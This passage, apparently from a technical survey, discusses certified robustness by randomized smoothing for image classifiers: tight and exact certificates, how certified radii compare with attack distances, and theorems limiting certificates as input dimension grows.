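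The guarantee can also vary. Delattre and colleagues study filters that flag unsafe requests, and certify that the probability of a flag stays above a low threshold τ instead of one half. For Gaussian noise the radius becomes σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, the radius is 1.28, twice the 0.64 for a threshold of one half, but it guarantees only that the filter would still flag more than 10% of the noisy copies.

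Two tight certificates also can't simply be combined. Suppose an input consists of an image and a string of bits, with Gaussian noise on the image (σ = 0.5), the bit-flipping noise from above, and p = 0.9. If an attacker changes one bit, "cat" keeps a probability of at least 0.6. If he shifts the image by 0.4, it keeps at least 0.685. But if he does both, the bound that Delattre and colleagues derive falls to 0.37, and the answer may change. The boundary of the worst-case classifier for the joint change depends on the bits and the image together, so neither separate certificate covers it.

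### Tight bounds and exact certificates

Ettedgui and colleagues define two lower bounds on the probability of "cat" under any shift of length at most ε. They differ only in the classifiers they cover:

- The noise-based certificate is the lowest value of P(h(x + δ + noise) = cat) over all such shifts δ and all classifiers h in the consistent set.
- The perfect certificate is the lowest value of P(f(x + δ + noise) = cat) over all such shifts δ, for the actual classifier f.

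This text calls the perfect certificate the "exact certificate". Lee and colleagues use "exact" similarly, for a certificate that is both sufficient and necessary for robustness. The exact certificate is never lower than the noise-based one, because f belongs to the consistent set. Ettedgui and colleagues call the difference between the two certificates the "underestimation".

Two classifiers that each take a single number show how large the difference can be. The input is x = 0, and the noise is uniform with γ = 1. Classifier A returns "dog" for inputs above 0.8 and "cat" everywhere else. Classifier B returns "dog" only for inputs between −0.1 and 0.1. Both return "cat" for 90% of the noisy copies of x, so both get the same certified radius of 0.8.

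At a shift of 0.4 to the right, A returns "cat" with probability 0.7, which equals the tight bound, so the underestimation is zero. A's smoothed answer changes as soon as the shift exceeds 0.8. B's "dog" interval covers at most a tenth of the noisy copies of any input, so its smoothed answer is "cat" everywhere and its true radius is unlimited. For shifts of up to 0.4, B's exact certificate is 0.9 and the tight bound is 0.7, so the underestimation is 0.2.

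No one can raise the bound for B without information that rules out A. More samples under the same noise won't help, because they only make the estimate of p more precise, and p is 0.9 for both. "Tight" means that the certifier has proved the best bound her measurement supports, but that bound can still be any distance from the truth. How large the distance is for real networks is an empirical question, which the next section covers.

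### Each shift has its own worst case

Pointwise tightness allows a different worst-case classifier for each shift. With Gaussian noise, no single classifier can attain the bound at every shift. The half-space that is worst for a shift δ has the highest probability of returning "cat" that any consistent classifier can have at x − δ, the same distance in the opposite direction. In the running example, that probability is 0.98.

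For its smoothed answer to change at both x + δ and x − δ at the smallest possible shift, a classifier with p = 0.9 should return "dog" on both sides of x, more than 0.82 away. This follows from applying the exchange argument to the average of the two shifted clouds. The classifier is one of the four in the table in the previous section, and its smoothed answer doesn't change until the shift reaches about 0.82. So at any shift between 0.64 and 0.82, a classifier can fail in either direction, but no single classifier fails in both.

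This difference comes from the noise, and it can disappear when the noise is uniform. Consider a classifier that returns "dog" everywhere outside the cube around x and in a small region at the cube's center that holds 10% of the noisy copies. If the attacker shifts x in any direction by a small enough amount, the shifted cube still contains the central "dog" region, and everything it newly covers is also "dog". This single classifier attains the bound in every direction, although, like the half-spaces, it need not resemble f.

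### Tight regions

Some certificates cover attacks that are limited in several ways at once, so a single radius can't express them. Rose and Oprea consider an attacker who may corrupt some number of training examples, change each by a limited amount, alter labels and also change the test input. A budget sets a limit for each of these, and the certificate is the region of all budgets under which the prediction provably stays the same. They call the region tight if, for every budget outside it, some learning procedure consistent with the measurements gives a different prediction on some corrupted input that the budget allows.

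One of their examples is bagging, where the only noise is the random draw of k training records, with replacement, from a set of n. Many networks each learn from a separate draw and then vote. If the attacker replaces m records, a draw includes at least one replaced record with probability 1 − (1 − m/n)^k. This probability has the same role as the share of the first cube outside the second, since draws without a replaced record are equally likely before and after the attack. Suppose n = 60,000 images of handwritten digits, k = 100, and 90% of the votes go to one digit and 10% to a single rival. The prediction is certified if the probability is below 0.4, which allows up to 305 replaced images. With 306, some learning procedure with the same votes could give a different answer. The proof of tightness assumes that all original and replaced records are distinct.

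A tight region of budgets is a weaker result than the one Cohen and colleagues proved for Gaussian noise. They showed that nobody can certify a set of shifts that contains the whole ℓ2 ball and any shift outside it. With uniform noise, the ℓ1 radius of 0.8 is tight because some shift just beyond it could change the answer, but other shifts outside the ℓ1 ball are safe. For example, moving two entries by 0.44 each gives an ℓ1 length of 0.88, and "cat" still has a probability of at least 0.508. The pointwise certificate covers such shifts, but reporting only the radius omits them.

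Rose and Oprea also distinguish two settings. In the information-limited setting, the certifier has only a lower bound on the top class's share of the votes and an upper bound on the runner-up's. A certificate is tight in this setting if nobody could certify a larger region from those two bounds without a further assumption about the learning procedure. In the full-information setting, the certifier can use more of the vote distribution, so a certificate that is tight for the two bounds may not be the best available.

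Even full information in this sense doesn't produce an exact certificate. Dvijotham and colleagues' divergence framework replaces the set of distributions the attacker can produce with a larger set, which contains every distribution within certain divergences of the original. Some of these distributions may not correspond to any change within the attacker's budget.

A certificate can also be tight for a consistent set that is larger than it needs to be. Rose and Oprea found an example in BagFlip, a 2022 method that draws random training records and then adds noise to them. Its certificate allows for learning procedures that are given the identity of the records in each draw, although BagFlip's procedures don't receive this information. The bound is tight for the larger set, but BagFlip's procedures may be more robust than it guarantees.

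### More than two classes

Lee and colleagues certify that the top class keeps more than half of the answers. With more than two classes, the top class can win without a majority, so they describe their radius as tight for two classes but only sufficient for more.

In the earlier example with "cat", "dog" and "fox", the radius was 0.64 from p alone and 0.73 from p and the bound on the rivals together. Whether 0.64 counts as tight depends on what the certifier measured. If she knows only that p = 0.9, the consistent set includes a classifier that returns "dog" on the remaining 10%, and for that classifier no larger radius would be correct. Once she knows that no rival has more than 0.05, that classifier is no longer in the set and the tight radius is 0.73.

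Yang and colleagues point out that many papers state their guarantee in terms of both pA and pB, but their implementations usually set pB to 1 − pA, as Cohen and colleagues did. A paper's theorem may therefore be tight given both numbers, while its experiments use only one. This shortcut discards information, since the certifier could count the answers for every class from the same samples. But it simplifies the statistics, because an upper bound on the strongest rival's probability requires bounds on all the rivals that hold at the same time. Lee and colleagues consider this hard to obtain when the probabilities come from sampling. Rose and Oprea estimate both numbers by dividing the permitted probability of error among all the classes, which loosens each bound.

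### Noise whose worst direction is unknown

A pointwise certificate can be tight at every shift and still lead to a false radius if the certifier checks the wrong shifts. Yang and colleagues note that computing the bound along one direction gives only an upper limit on the radius, unless the noise is symmetric enough to make that direction the worst. With uniform noise and γ = 1, a certifier who checked only shifts that move two entries equally would find an ℓ1 radius of 0.90. But moving one entry by 0.85 can reduce the probability of "cat" to 0.475, so that radius would be unsound.

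When nobody knows the worst direction, a sound certificate has to allow for more than the attacker can do. For Laplace noise, Rose and Oprea prove that the worst ℓ1 shift changes one entry and the worst ℓ∞ shift moves every entry by the full budget. No single ℓ2 shift is worst for every value of p, so they use a larger shift that is at least as harmful as any the attacker could make. For an image of 784 pixels, this shift moves 28 pixels by the full budget each, so its ℓ2 length is about 5.3 times the attacker's budget. For uniform noise and ℓ2 distance, the worst shift is the one that leaves the least overlap, but they have no exact formula for that overlap and use a lower bound. Both ℓ2 certificates are sound, but neither radius is proved tight.

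## How far can a tight bound lie below the true radius?

Suppose the base classifier f depends only on the first entry of its input. It returns "dog" on stripes 0.01 wide, one every 0.1, and "cat" everywhere else, so "dog" covers 10% of the space. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 spreads the noisy copies of any input across dozens of stripes, so f returns "cat" on 90% of the copies. The smoothed classifier g therefore returns "cat" everywhere. Its true radius is unlimited, but the tight certificate is still σΦ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.64.

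Even with a fairly coarse pattern of stripes 0.1 wide, one per unit of length, p stays between 0.898 and 0.902 at every input.

At a shift of 1, the tight bound on the probability of "cat" is 0.24, and at a shift of 2 it is 0.003. The exact certificate is 0.9 at both. The bound is much lower because the worst-case classifier has all its errors on the side the attacker moves toward. If half the errors lie on that side and the other half are spread evenly, the true radius is about 0.78.

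The gap between a tight bound and the true radius depends on where the classifier's errors lie. For a trained network, that has to be measured or inferred from the shape of its decision boundary.

### Decision boundaries with sharp tips

Ettedgui and colleagues prove how the gap depends on the boundary's shape in one special case. Their noise is uniform on an ℓ2 ball of radius r around the input, instead of on the cube used in the previous section. The base classifier returns "dog" inside a cone and "cat" outside it, and x sits at the cone's tip. The half-angle θ is the angle between the cone's axis and its side. The boundary is almost flat when θ is close to 90°, and the tip is sharp when θ is small.

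The strongest attack moves x straight into the cone along its axis. If the attacker adds a sideways step, the noise ball covers some new points of the cone and no longer covers others. Each new point has a mirror image in the plane halfway between the ball's centers before and after the step. That image is closer to the axis, so it also lies in the cone, and it is one of the points the ball no longer covers. The sideways step therefore never gains more "dog" points than it loses.

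A shift of length ε along the axis leaves one crescent of the old ball behind and covers a new crescent of the same size in front. The tight bound is computed for the worst case, in which the crescent left behind is all "cat" and the new one is all "dog". For the cones in the theorem, the crescent left behind is all "cat", but the new one is "dog" only inside the cone. The gap between the exact certificate and the tight bound is therefore the share of the shifted ball that lies in the new crescent but outside the cone.

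This share grows as the tip gets sharper. It is zero when cos θ = ε/2r, because the cone then contains the whole new crescent. At θ = 0 the cone has no volume, so f returns "cat" essentially everywhere and the gap is the entire crescent. In high dimensions the crescent makes up nearly the whole ball, even for a short shift, so this gap tends to 1. The bound then guarantees almost nothing about f, although f is essentially constant.

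The following values are for a half-angle of 60° and a noise ball of radius 1.

| Entries in the input | p at x | Tight bound at a shift of 0.2 | Exact certificate at a shift of 0.2 | Certified radius | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| 784 | 1.00 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The certificate is nearly exact for inputs with three entries, but with 784 entries the true radius is about twelve times the certified one. The cone fills a quarter of a three-dimensional ball centered at its tip, but less than a millionth of a 100-dimensional one. In high dimensions, f therefore hardly ever misclassifies noisy copies of x, but the certificate reflects this only through p, which cannot exceed 1.

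Ettedgui and colleagues prove the limit of 1 only for θ = 0. For other angles they ran simulations with 200,000 samples per angle and dimension, and found that the gap became large for almost every angle in high dimensions. The theorem also holds for boundaries made of two flat pieces that meet at an edge. These are closer to the boundaries of many common networks, which consist of flat pieces.

Much of the gap in the table, however, comes from the uniform noise, which never reaches points outside the ball. With Gaussian noise, 784 entries and a certifier who knows p exactly, the true radius is about 1.1 times the certified radius for a half-angle of 60°, 1.5 times for 30° and 3 times for 10°. The ratios are almost the same with 100 entries, so under Gaussian noise a sharper tip still widens the gap, but adding dimensions barely changes it.

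### Signs of a gap in trained networks

A theorem about cones does not show whether trained networks have boundaries like this. Ettedgui and colleagues looked for evidence by making the noise ball slightly larger and checking whether p rose or fell. One classifier that attains the tight bound returns "dog" everywhere outside the original ball, so its p must fall as the ball grows. If p rises for f, then f differs from this worst case, and the bound may be too low.

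They used three networks that Yang and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. The training noise was uniform with a radius of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. For each photograph, they compared p at the training radius with p at a radius 0.05 larger. p rose for nearly half of the correctly classified photographs, and they take this as the share of cases where further measurements could raise the bound.

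According to their proposition, a rise in p proves that the bound is not exact, but the proof covers only worst-case classifiers that err everywhere outside the ball. To attain the bound at one particular shift, f needs to return "dog" only in the crescent that this shift newly covers. Suppose it returns "cat" everywhere else outside the ball. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 entries, and in that many dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. So when the radius grows from 0.25 to 0.30, almost every noisy copy lands about 0.30 from x. If the shift is very short, its crescent doesn't reach that far, so f returns "cat" for all those copies and p rises even though the bound for that shift is exact.

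A fall in p doesn't prove that the bound is exact either, since f may err at a distance of 0.30 and still be right in the crescents next to the ball. The test also doesn't measure the size of the gap, so a photograph counts the same whether its true radius is 1% larger than the certified one or ten times larger. The result suggests that the worst case often describes a trained network poorly, at least under uniform noise.

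### Trying every change of one or two pixels

When the entries of an input take only a few values, we can sometimes find out what an attacker can achieve by trying every allowed change. Lee and colleagues did this with MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They set every pixel to black or white and smoothed a neural network with noise that flips pixels at random. An attacker who may change one pixel has 784 options, and allowing a second change adds 306,936 pairs.

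| Pixels the attacker may change | Test images correct and certified | Test images correct and robust according to the search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 77.4% | 92.6% |

For one-pixel changes, the certificate fails to certify few robust images, and Lee and colleagues call it reasonably tight. For two-pixel changes, it fails to certify about one in six, which they call too pessimistic. The certified share falls to 53.9% for three pixels and 9.7% for seven. It is unknown how much of that decline reflects a real loss of robustness, because Lee and colleagues stopped their search at two pixels. Searching three would have added 80 million combinations per image.

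This comparison is the most direct evidence of a gap in a neural network, because it doesn't depend on how strong an attack is. But assuming the worst-case classifier causes only part of the shortfall. Lee and colleagues certify only images whose top class keeps a majority, which is stricter than necessary with ten digits. They also replace p with a lower bound estimated from 100,000 samples. Both choices reduce the share of images certified, and a certifier could avoid some of that loss without knowing anything about the network's structure.

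In another experiment they avoided sampling. They smoothed a decision tree that predicts a property of molecules from 1,024 yes-or-no features. Because the tree's structure is simple, they could compute both p and the exact certificate. On average, the exact certificate was 0.358 higher than the black-box bound when the attacker could change one feature, and 0.402 higher when the attacker could change two. Both values are probabilities, and an input is certified only if the value exceeds one half, so gaps this large can easily decide whether an input is certified.

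### What attacks can add

An exhaustive search is out of the question for full-size photographs, so researchers run attacks instead. Let R be the certified radius, T the true radius, and D the shortest distance at which an attack succeeds. Then R ≤ T ≤ D, and

D/R = (D/T) × (T/R).

The factor T/R is the looseness of the certificate, and D/T is the weakness of the attack. An experiment measures only their product.

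It is easy to construct a case where an attack misses. If we add a large "dog" region to the striped classifier from the start of this section, beginning 2 units from x in one direction, the true radius drops from unlimited to 1.93. Only about 3 in 100,000 noisy copies of x reach the new region, so p is still 0.900. An attacker who draws 1,000 noisy copies to decide which way to move will most likely see none that reach it. If the search fails, the attacker cannot tell whether the true radius is 1.93 or unlimited.

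Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, using images that it had labeled correctly and certified. They used a form of projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps, each making the current label less likely, and returns to the permitted ball whenever a step leaves it. The attack succeeded on 17% of the images within 1.5 times the certified radius, and on 53% within twice the radius.

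The attack's successes show that for just over half of the images, the true radius is at most twice the certified radius, and no better attack could change that. So the certificate is not extremely loose for typical photographs at this noise level. For the other 47% of images, the true radius may be far larger, or the attack may have missed an adversarial example within twice the certified radius.

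*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) makes a similar comparison for a model that returns a number instead of a class. The network estimates the angle of a rotated handwritten digit. The smoothed model returns the average of the network's estimates over noisy copies of the image, and the certificate gives a radius within which this average moves by no more than 10°. The certificate uses the mean and variance of the estimates, the steepness of the average, and the known range of angles. This is more information than p alone provides, but a large gap remained. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius averaged 0.146, while projected gradient descent needed an average distance of 0.504 to exceed the 10° limit. The ratio of attack distance to certified radius averaged 3.4 across images.

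That average covers 82 of the 100 images Zhang and Frank tested. They left out the other 18 because the attack found no adversarial example within a distance of 5.0, the limit of its search. If those images had certified radii near the average, their ratios would be above 30, and including them would raise the average considerably. On two of the 82 images, the attack succeeded inside the certified radius, so those certificates were false. Zhang and Frank attribute this to sampling error, which they expect to affect up to 5% of images at the confidence level they chose.

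Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, report a much larger gap. They ran three black-box attacks on smoothed ImageNet classifiers, with 200 images and up to 2,000 queries per attack. The attacks needed perturbations at least 30 times as large as the certified radii.

These results don't show that the certificates are 30 times too small. Some of the classifiers used very little noise. With σ = 0.05, even 100,000 unanimous answers certify a radius of only about 0.19 at the usual 0.1% chance of error, so sampling alone keeps R small. The attacks also differed greatly. Judging by the averages that Maho and colleagues plot, an attack called RayS needed distances of roughly 12 to 16, while HopSkipJump needed roughly 20 to 50. The average true radius can't exceed the best attack's average distance, so much of HopSkipJump's distance was unnecessary, and RayS may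 have overshot too.

Maho and colleagues explain why smoothing makes these attacks inefficient. All three attacks look for the decision boundary by binary search. They take one image on each side, test the midpoint, keep the half that contains the boundary, and repeat. The classifiers under attack voted over only 10 to 100 noisy copies, so near the boundary the same image can get different labels on successive queries, which sends the search in the wrong direction. When the classifier used fewer copies, all three attacks needed larger changes to the image. The number of copies has no effect on g or its true radius, so the extra distance came mainly from these search errors.

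Part of the discrepancy may be real. For one image, Maho and colleagues used full access to the network to find an adversarial example for f, then kept moving in the same direction. The answer of the smoothed classifier g changed only after a further distance of about 4.0. This is again an upper limit on the true radius, since g's boundary may be closer in some other direction.

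## Why do black-box certificates weaken as inputs get larger?

The radius σΦ⁻¹(p) doesn't depend on the number of entries in the input. But it is an ℓ2 distance, and changing every pixel slightly adds up to a larger ℓ2 distance when there are more pixels, so a fixed radius guarantees less against such attacks as images get larger. Several theorems from 2020 and 2021 show that, under fairly general conditions, changing the noise can't solve this problem if the certifier uses only p.

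### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

Let d be the number of entries in the input. Changing every entry by t produces a change of ℓ∞ size t and ℓ2 size t√d, and no change of ℓ∞ size t has a larger ℓ2 size. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d.

CIFAR-10 images have d = 3,072 pixel values, and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers changes of up to 2.3 brightness steps out of 255 in every value. ImageNet images have d = 150,528, and an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 covers only 0.66 of a step. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) notes that computer vision researchers usually study attacks of 8 or 16 steps. Covering 8 steps on ImageNet takes an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. With p = 0.9, the noise would need a standard deviation 9.5 times the full range from black to white.

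Converting the ℓ2 certificate into an ℓ∞ certificate loses nothing. Gaussian noise certifies exactly the ℓ2 ball, and a half-space classifier whose boundary faces a corner of the ℓ∞ ball attains the bound at that corner. Certifying a larger ℓ∞ radius therefore requires different noise or more information about the classifier. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would suit other distances as naturally as Gaussian noise suits ℓ2.

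### Independent noise in each entry

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) showed that this fails for a wide class of noise drawn independently for each entry. The result covers all ℓq distances, where the ℓq size of a change is the qth root of the sum of the qth powers of its absolute entries. (The papers write ℓp, but p is the top-class probability here.) For q above 2, the largest certifiable radius falls as d^(1/q − 1/2). For ℓ∞ this is 1/√d, the same rate as for Gaussian noise.

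Black-box certificates weaken as inputs get larger because averaging over more entries shrinks the noise but not a shift applied to every entry. Suppose the noise in each entry is independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let the base classifier average z − x over all d entries of the noisy input z, where x is the clean input, and return "dog" if the average is above a threshold c. The averaged noise has a standard deviation of σ/√d, but if the attacker moves every entry by t, the average also moves by t.

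Cantelli's inequality limits the tails of any distribution with a given variance. For p = 0.9, it implies that c is at most 3σ/√d and that "dog" wins once the average has moved by more than 4σ/√d. So no independent noise with this σ can certify an ℓ∞ radius above 4σ/√d. Gaussian noise already certifies 1.28σ/√d, so other independent noise can improve on it by a factor of about three at most, at any image size.

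Other noise can certify a much smaller radius than Gaussian noise. For an image with 3,072 entries, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the tight ℓ∞ radius is 2.9 brightness steps with Gaussian noise but 0.07 with uniform noise on a cube, because the cubes around the original and shifted images barely overlap once all 3,072 entries move.

### Noise shaped to fit the attack

Yang and colleagues worked out which noise shape suits which distance. If the noise is uniform on a region of volume 1, the tight bound falls by the share of the region that the shifted copy no longer covers, as with the cube earlier. For a short shift, this share is the shift's length times the area of the region's projection along that direction. The best shape keeps this loss small even in the direction that most helps the attacker.

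The following are the largest losses in two dimensions for a short shift of size r.

| Noise region | Loss against an ℓ1 attacker | Loss against an ℓ∞ attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Square | r | 2r |
| Disc | 1.13r | 1.60r |
| Diamond | 1.41r | 1.41r |

The optimal shapes are called Wulff crystals, after the physicist George Wulff, who proposed in 1901 that a crystal takes the shape with the least surface energy for its volume. The Wulff crystal is a cube for ℓ1 and a ball for ℓ2. For ℓ∞, it is a diamond in two dimensions and in three dimensions a rhombic dodecahedron, which has twelve diamond-shaped faces.

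The result also holds for noise whose density contours have these shapes, but only for inputs with p just above one half. That fits the ℓ1 radii given earlier, where uniform noise did best at p = 0.9 and worst at p = 0.99.

On ImageNet, uniform noise gave correct, certified answers on 25% of images at an ℓ1 radius of 4.0, compared with 14% for the previous best method, which used Laplace noise. For ℓ2, none of the noise shapes Yang and colleagues tried beat Gaussian noise. For ℓ∞, the ideal shape is hard to sample from in high dimensions, but a ball comes within a constant factor of it. Gaussian noise has spherical contours, so its shape is already close to the best for ℓ∞, but the certified radius still falls as 1/√d.

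Researchers looking for better ℓ2 noise have since found similar limits. Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, derived the radius for one new family of distributions and found that it approaches the standard Gaussian formula as d grows. Rostermundt and Anderson proved that when noise is drawn from a mixture of Gaussians, the method's ℓ2 radius comes from the best of its standard Gaussian components.

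### A limit on every smoothing scheme

Yang and colleagues also proved a limit that covers any noise, even noise whose distribution varies from input to input. Such a theorem must assume the smoothed classifier is somewhat accurate, because enormous noise makes the noisy copies of all images look alike, and the classifier is then perfectly robust but can't tell images apart.

Let Q(x) be the distribution of the noisy copies of x. A smoothing scheme is useful with radius r, margin s and separation a if it meets two conditions:

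- Robustness: if x and y are less than r apart, every region with probability at least 1/2 + s under Q(x) has probability at least 1/2 under Q(y).
- Accuracy: if x and y are at least 1 apart, the probability of some region differs by at least a between Q(x) and Q(y).

A region is the set of inputs that some base classifier labels "cat". The first condition means that a top-class probability of 1/2 + s certifies radius r for every base classifier. The second means that at least one base classifier can still distinguish x from y under the noise.

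For ℓ2 distance, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 meets both conditions, with s = 0.4, r = 0.64 and a = 0.68. For ℓ∞ distance on inputs with 3,072 entries, the same noise gives r = 0.012. Raising σ to 27.7 brings r back to 0.64, but a drops to 0.014 because two images that differ in a single pixel value then have noisy copies with almost the same distribution.

The theorem states that

r ≤ K·(s/a)^(1/4) / C₂,

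provided that s/a is below some fixed constant. K is another constant, and C₂ is a property of the distance called its cotype-2 constant. For ℓq with q above 2, C₂ grows at least as fast as d^(1/2 − 1/q), so r must fall at the rate that Kumar and colleagues found.

To prove this, Yang and colleagues treat the scheme as a map that sends each input x to the distribution Q(x). They measure the distance between two distributions by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to the same region. The robustness condition roughly requires the map to send nearby inputs to nearby distributions, and the accuracy condition requires it to send distant inputs to distributions that are far apart. Together they make the map a low-distortion embedding, and cotype limits which spaces can be embedded this way.

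Cotype concerns the size of sums with random signs. If d vectors each move a different entry by 1, their sum with random plus or minus signs has ℓ2 size √d, but its ℓ∞ size stays 1 as d grows. Total variation behaves more like ℓ2. If d separate moves each change a distribution by a similar small amount, some choice of signs gives a combined move that changes it by at least a constant times √d times that amount.

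The limit follows directly from this when the noise is the same for every input. Moving one entry by 1 must change the distribution by at least a. That move consists of 1/r steps of length r, so each step must change the distribution by at least ra. If the attacker moves all d entries by r, with suitable signs, the distribution therefore changes by roughly ra√d. In ℓ∞ this is still a move of size r, for which the robustness condition allows a change of only about s, so r can't be much larger than s/(a√d). The full proof also handles noise that varies with the input, but its bound has a weaker dependence on s/a.

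Under the theorem, the certified radius r can't grow with the input dimension d when q is at most 2. Yang and colleagues point out that the ℓ1 radii they certified on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are of the same order, although ImageNet images have 49 times as many entries. Gaussian noise reaches the theorem's limit to within a constant factor for every q ≥ 1. Because the theorem's constants are unspecified, it shows how the limit scales with d but doesn't give the maximum radius for an image of a particular size.

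### How much noise a certificate needs

Blum and colleagues prove that if a noise distribution certifies an ℓ∞ radius r for every base classifier on inputs with d entries, the noise variance must be at least of order r²d in 99% of those entries. They find at least d/2 mutually perpendicular directions in which a shift of ℓ∞ size r has an ℓ2 length of at least r√(d/2). The noise must spread widely enough along each direction to hide such a shift. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared spreads add up to at least order r²d², or an average of order r²d per entry.

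Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise will eventually dominate the image as images get larger, because pixel values have a fixed range. How soon this happens depends on constants they did not try to optimize. For 8 brightness steps on ImageNet, two classes and p = 0.9, their theorem requires a typical noise level of only 0.24 per entry, although Gaussian noise needs 9.5. Yang and colleagues also consider large noise to be only indirect evidence, since a classifier may still be able to read a very noisy image. Blum and colleagues have stronger support for their practical conclusion that certifying an ℓ2 radius with Gaussian noise and dividing by √d is almost the best way to certify ℓ∞ by smoothing.

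Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, proved a limit on the ℓ2 radius itself, for all continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin:

r < (5/√d)·L(p),

where L(p) is the radius of the ball that holds a share p of the noise. (The exact share is p/(1 − 5·10⁻⁷), which matters only when p is extremely close to 1.) It is easy to read the factor 1/√d as meaning that ℓ2 certificates shrink as images grow. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, describe the result this way.

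But L(p) also depends on d. The length of Gaussian noise is about σ√d, because each entry adds about σ² to the squared length. The two factors of √d cancel, which leaves a limit of about 5σ. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.999, the limit is 2.60 for a CIFAR-10-sized image and 2.51 for an ImageNet-sized one. The certified radius is 1.55 for both.

The radius shrinks in the plots by Wu and colleagues and by Xia and colleagues because they set σ = 1/√d. This keeps the total length of the noise roughly fixed, so the noise in each entry shrinks as d grows, and the radius shrinks with it. The theorem adds a limit relative to the noise level. Unless p is extremely close to 1, no symmetric noise with the same total length as Gaussian noise can certify an ℓ2 radius much above 5σ. *Completing the Picture* reports a small gap between this kind of limit and the radii certified on real data.

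### What the theorems assume

All these theorems limit the radius a certifier can prove from p, but not the true radius. For the striped classifier from the previous section, the true radius is unlimited however many dimensions the input has.

Yang and colleagues name two possible ways to avoid the limit their theorem sets. The first is to collect more information about the base classifier. Dvijotham and colleagues did this with an algorithm about 100 times slower than methods that use only p, and *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) does it by adding measurements under a second noise distribution. The second is to exploit the presence of more than two classes, since they proved the theorem only for two. Current certificates for many classes do not benefit from this because they bound the top class and the runner-up separately, and the theorem applies to each bound. A certificate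 that considered how the classes change together might do better.

The accuracy condition is also stricter than some classifiers need. It applies to every pair of inputs at least 1 apart in ℓ∞ distance, including two photographs that differ only in one pixel, which is black in one and white in the other. A classifier can separate cats from dogs without telling these photographs apart, so it could tolerate noise that violates the condition.

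### Sharper images tolerate more noise

Cohen and colleagues argued in 2019 that a higher-resolution image tolerates more noise before its content disappears, so the operator can use a larger σ and certify a larger radius. They were responding to a related concern that a fixed ℓ2 radius is less impressive for a larger image.

Suppose a classifier for images of 56 by 56 pixels has p = 0.9 with σ = 0.5, so its ℓ2 radius is 0.64. To classify the same picture at 224 by 224, we replace each block of 4 by 4 pixels with its average and pass the smaller image to the old classifier. Averaging 16 independent noise values divides their standard deviation by 4. Noise with σ = 2.0 on the large image therefore becomes noise with σ = 0.5 on the small one, so p is still 0.9. The certified ℓ2 radius rises to 2.56, but √d is also four times larger, so the ℓ∞ radius stays at 1.7 brightness steps.

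If d grows only because a camera samples the same scene more finely, the ℓ∞ certificate need not weaken. The noise swamps each pixel, as Blum and colleagues predict, because its standard deviation is twice the full brightness range. The picture remains readable because neighboring pixels carry nearly the same information. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' theorem. The larger noise makes a change in a single pixel value harder to detect, so the separation a falls from 0.68 to 0.20, but the classifier never relied on such changes.

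Averaging pixels keeps the ℓ∞ radius from falling but doesn't raise it, and it fails when the right label depends on details a few pixels wide, which it would erase. Real datasets also differ in more than resolution. With σ = 1.00, Cohen and colleagues' classifiers were correct and certified on 14% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, close to the 12% given earlier for ImageNet at a radius of 3.0. The ℓ2 radius is twice as large for ImageNet, but √d is seven times as large, so the ℓ∞ radius is 2.0 brightness steps, compared with 6.9 for CIFAR-10.

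That comparison is rough, since ImageNet has a thousand classes instead of ten, and Cohen and colleagues did not try any σ above 1.00. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* says the ℓ2 radius does not increase on large datasets. In Cohen and colleagues' results it seems to increase, but not nearly enough to make up for the extra pixels.

### Splitting the image

Some methods lower the dimension before they add noise. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes one approach based on the manifold hypothesis, the idea that natural images lie in a set with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. Projecting an input onto such a set can remove much of an attacker's change.

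Xia and colleagues split each image into two smaller ones. One diagonal pair of pixels from every 2-by-2 block goes to the first sub-image, and the other pair goes to the second. Two networks classify noisy copies of the sub-images, one network for each, and the final answer is the class with the highest average probability.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of "cat" for the two networks, in a problem with two classes. If the attacker changes the sub-images by ℓ2 lengths of a and b, those probabilities are still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − a/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) − b/σ). "Cat" wins if they add up to more than 1, which these lower bounds guarantee when a + b < σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)). For a change of total length R, the sum a + b is largest when the attacker divides the change equally, and it is then √2·R. The certified radius is therefore

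R = (σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

With σ = 0.5 and p₁ = p₂ = 0.9, this gives a radius of 0.91, compared with 0.64 for ordinary smoothing with the same p. The radius increases only if each network does nearly as well on half the pixels as a single network does on all of them, which is often the case because neighboring pixels are similar. At a radius of 0.5, with networks trained on noisy images, the share of images both correctly classified and certified rose from 42.4% to 50.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 48.4% to 52.0% on ImageNet.

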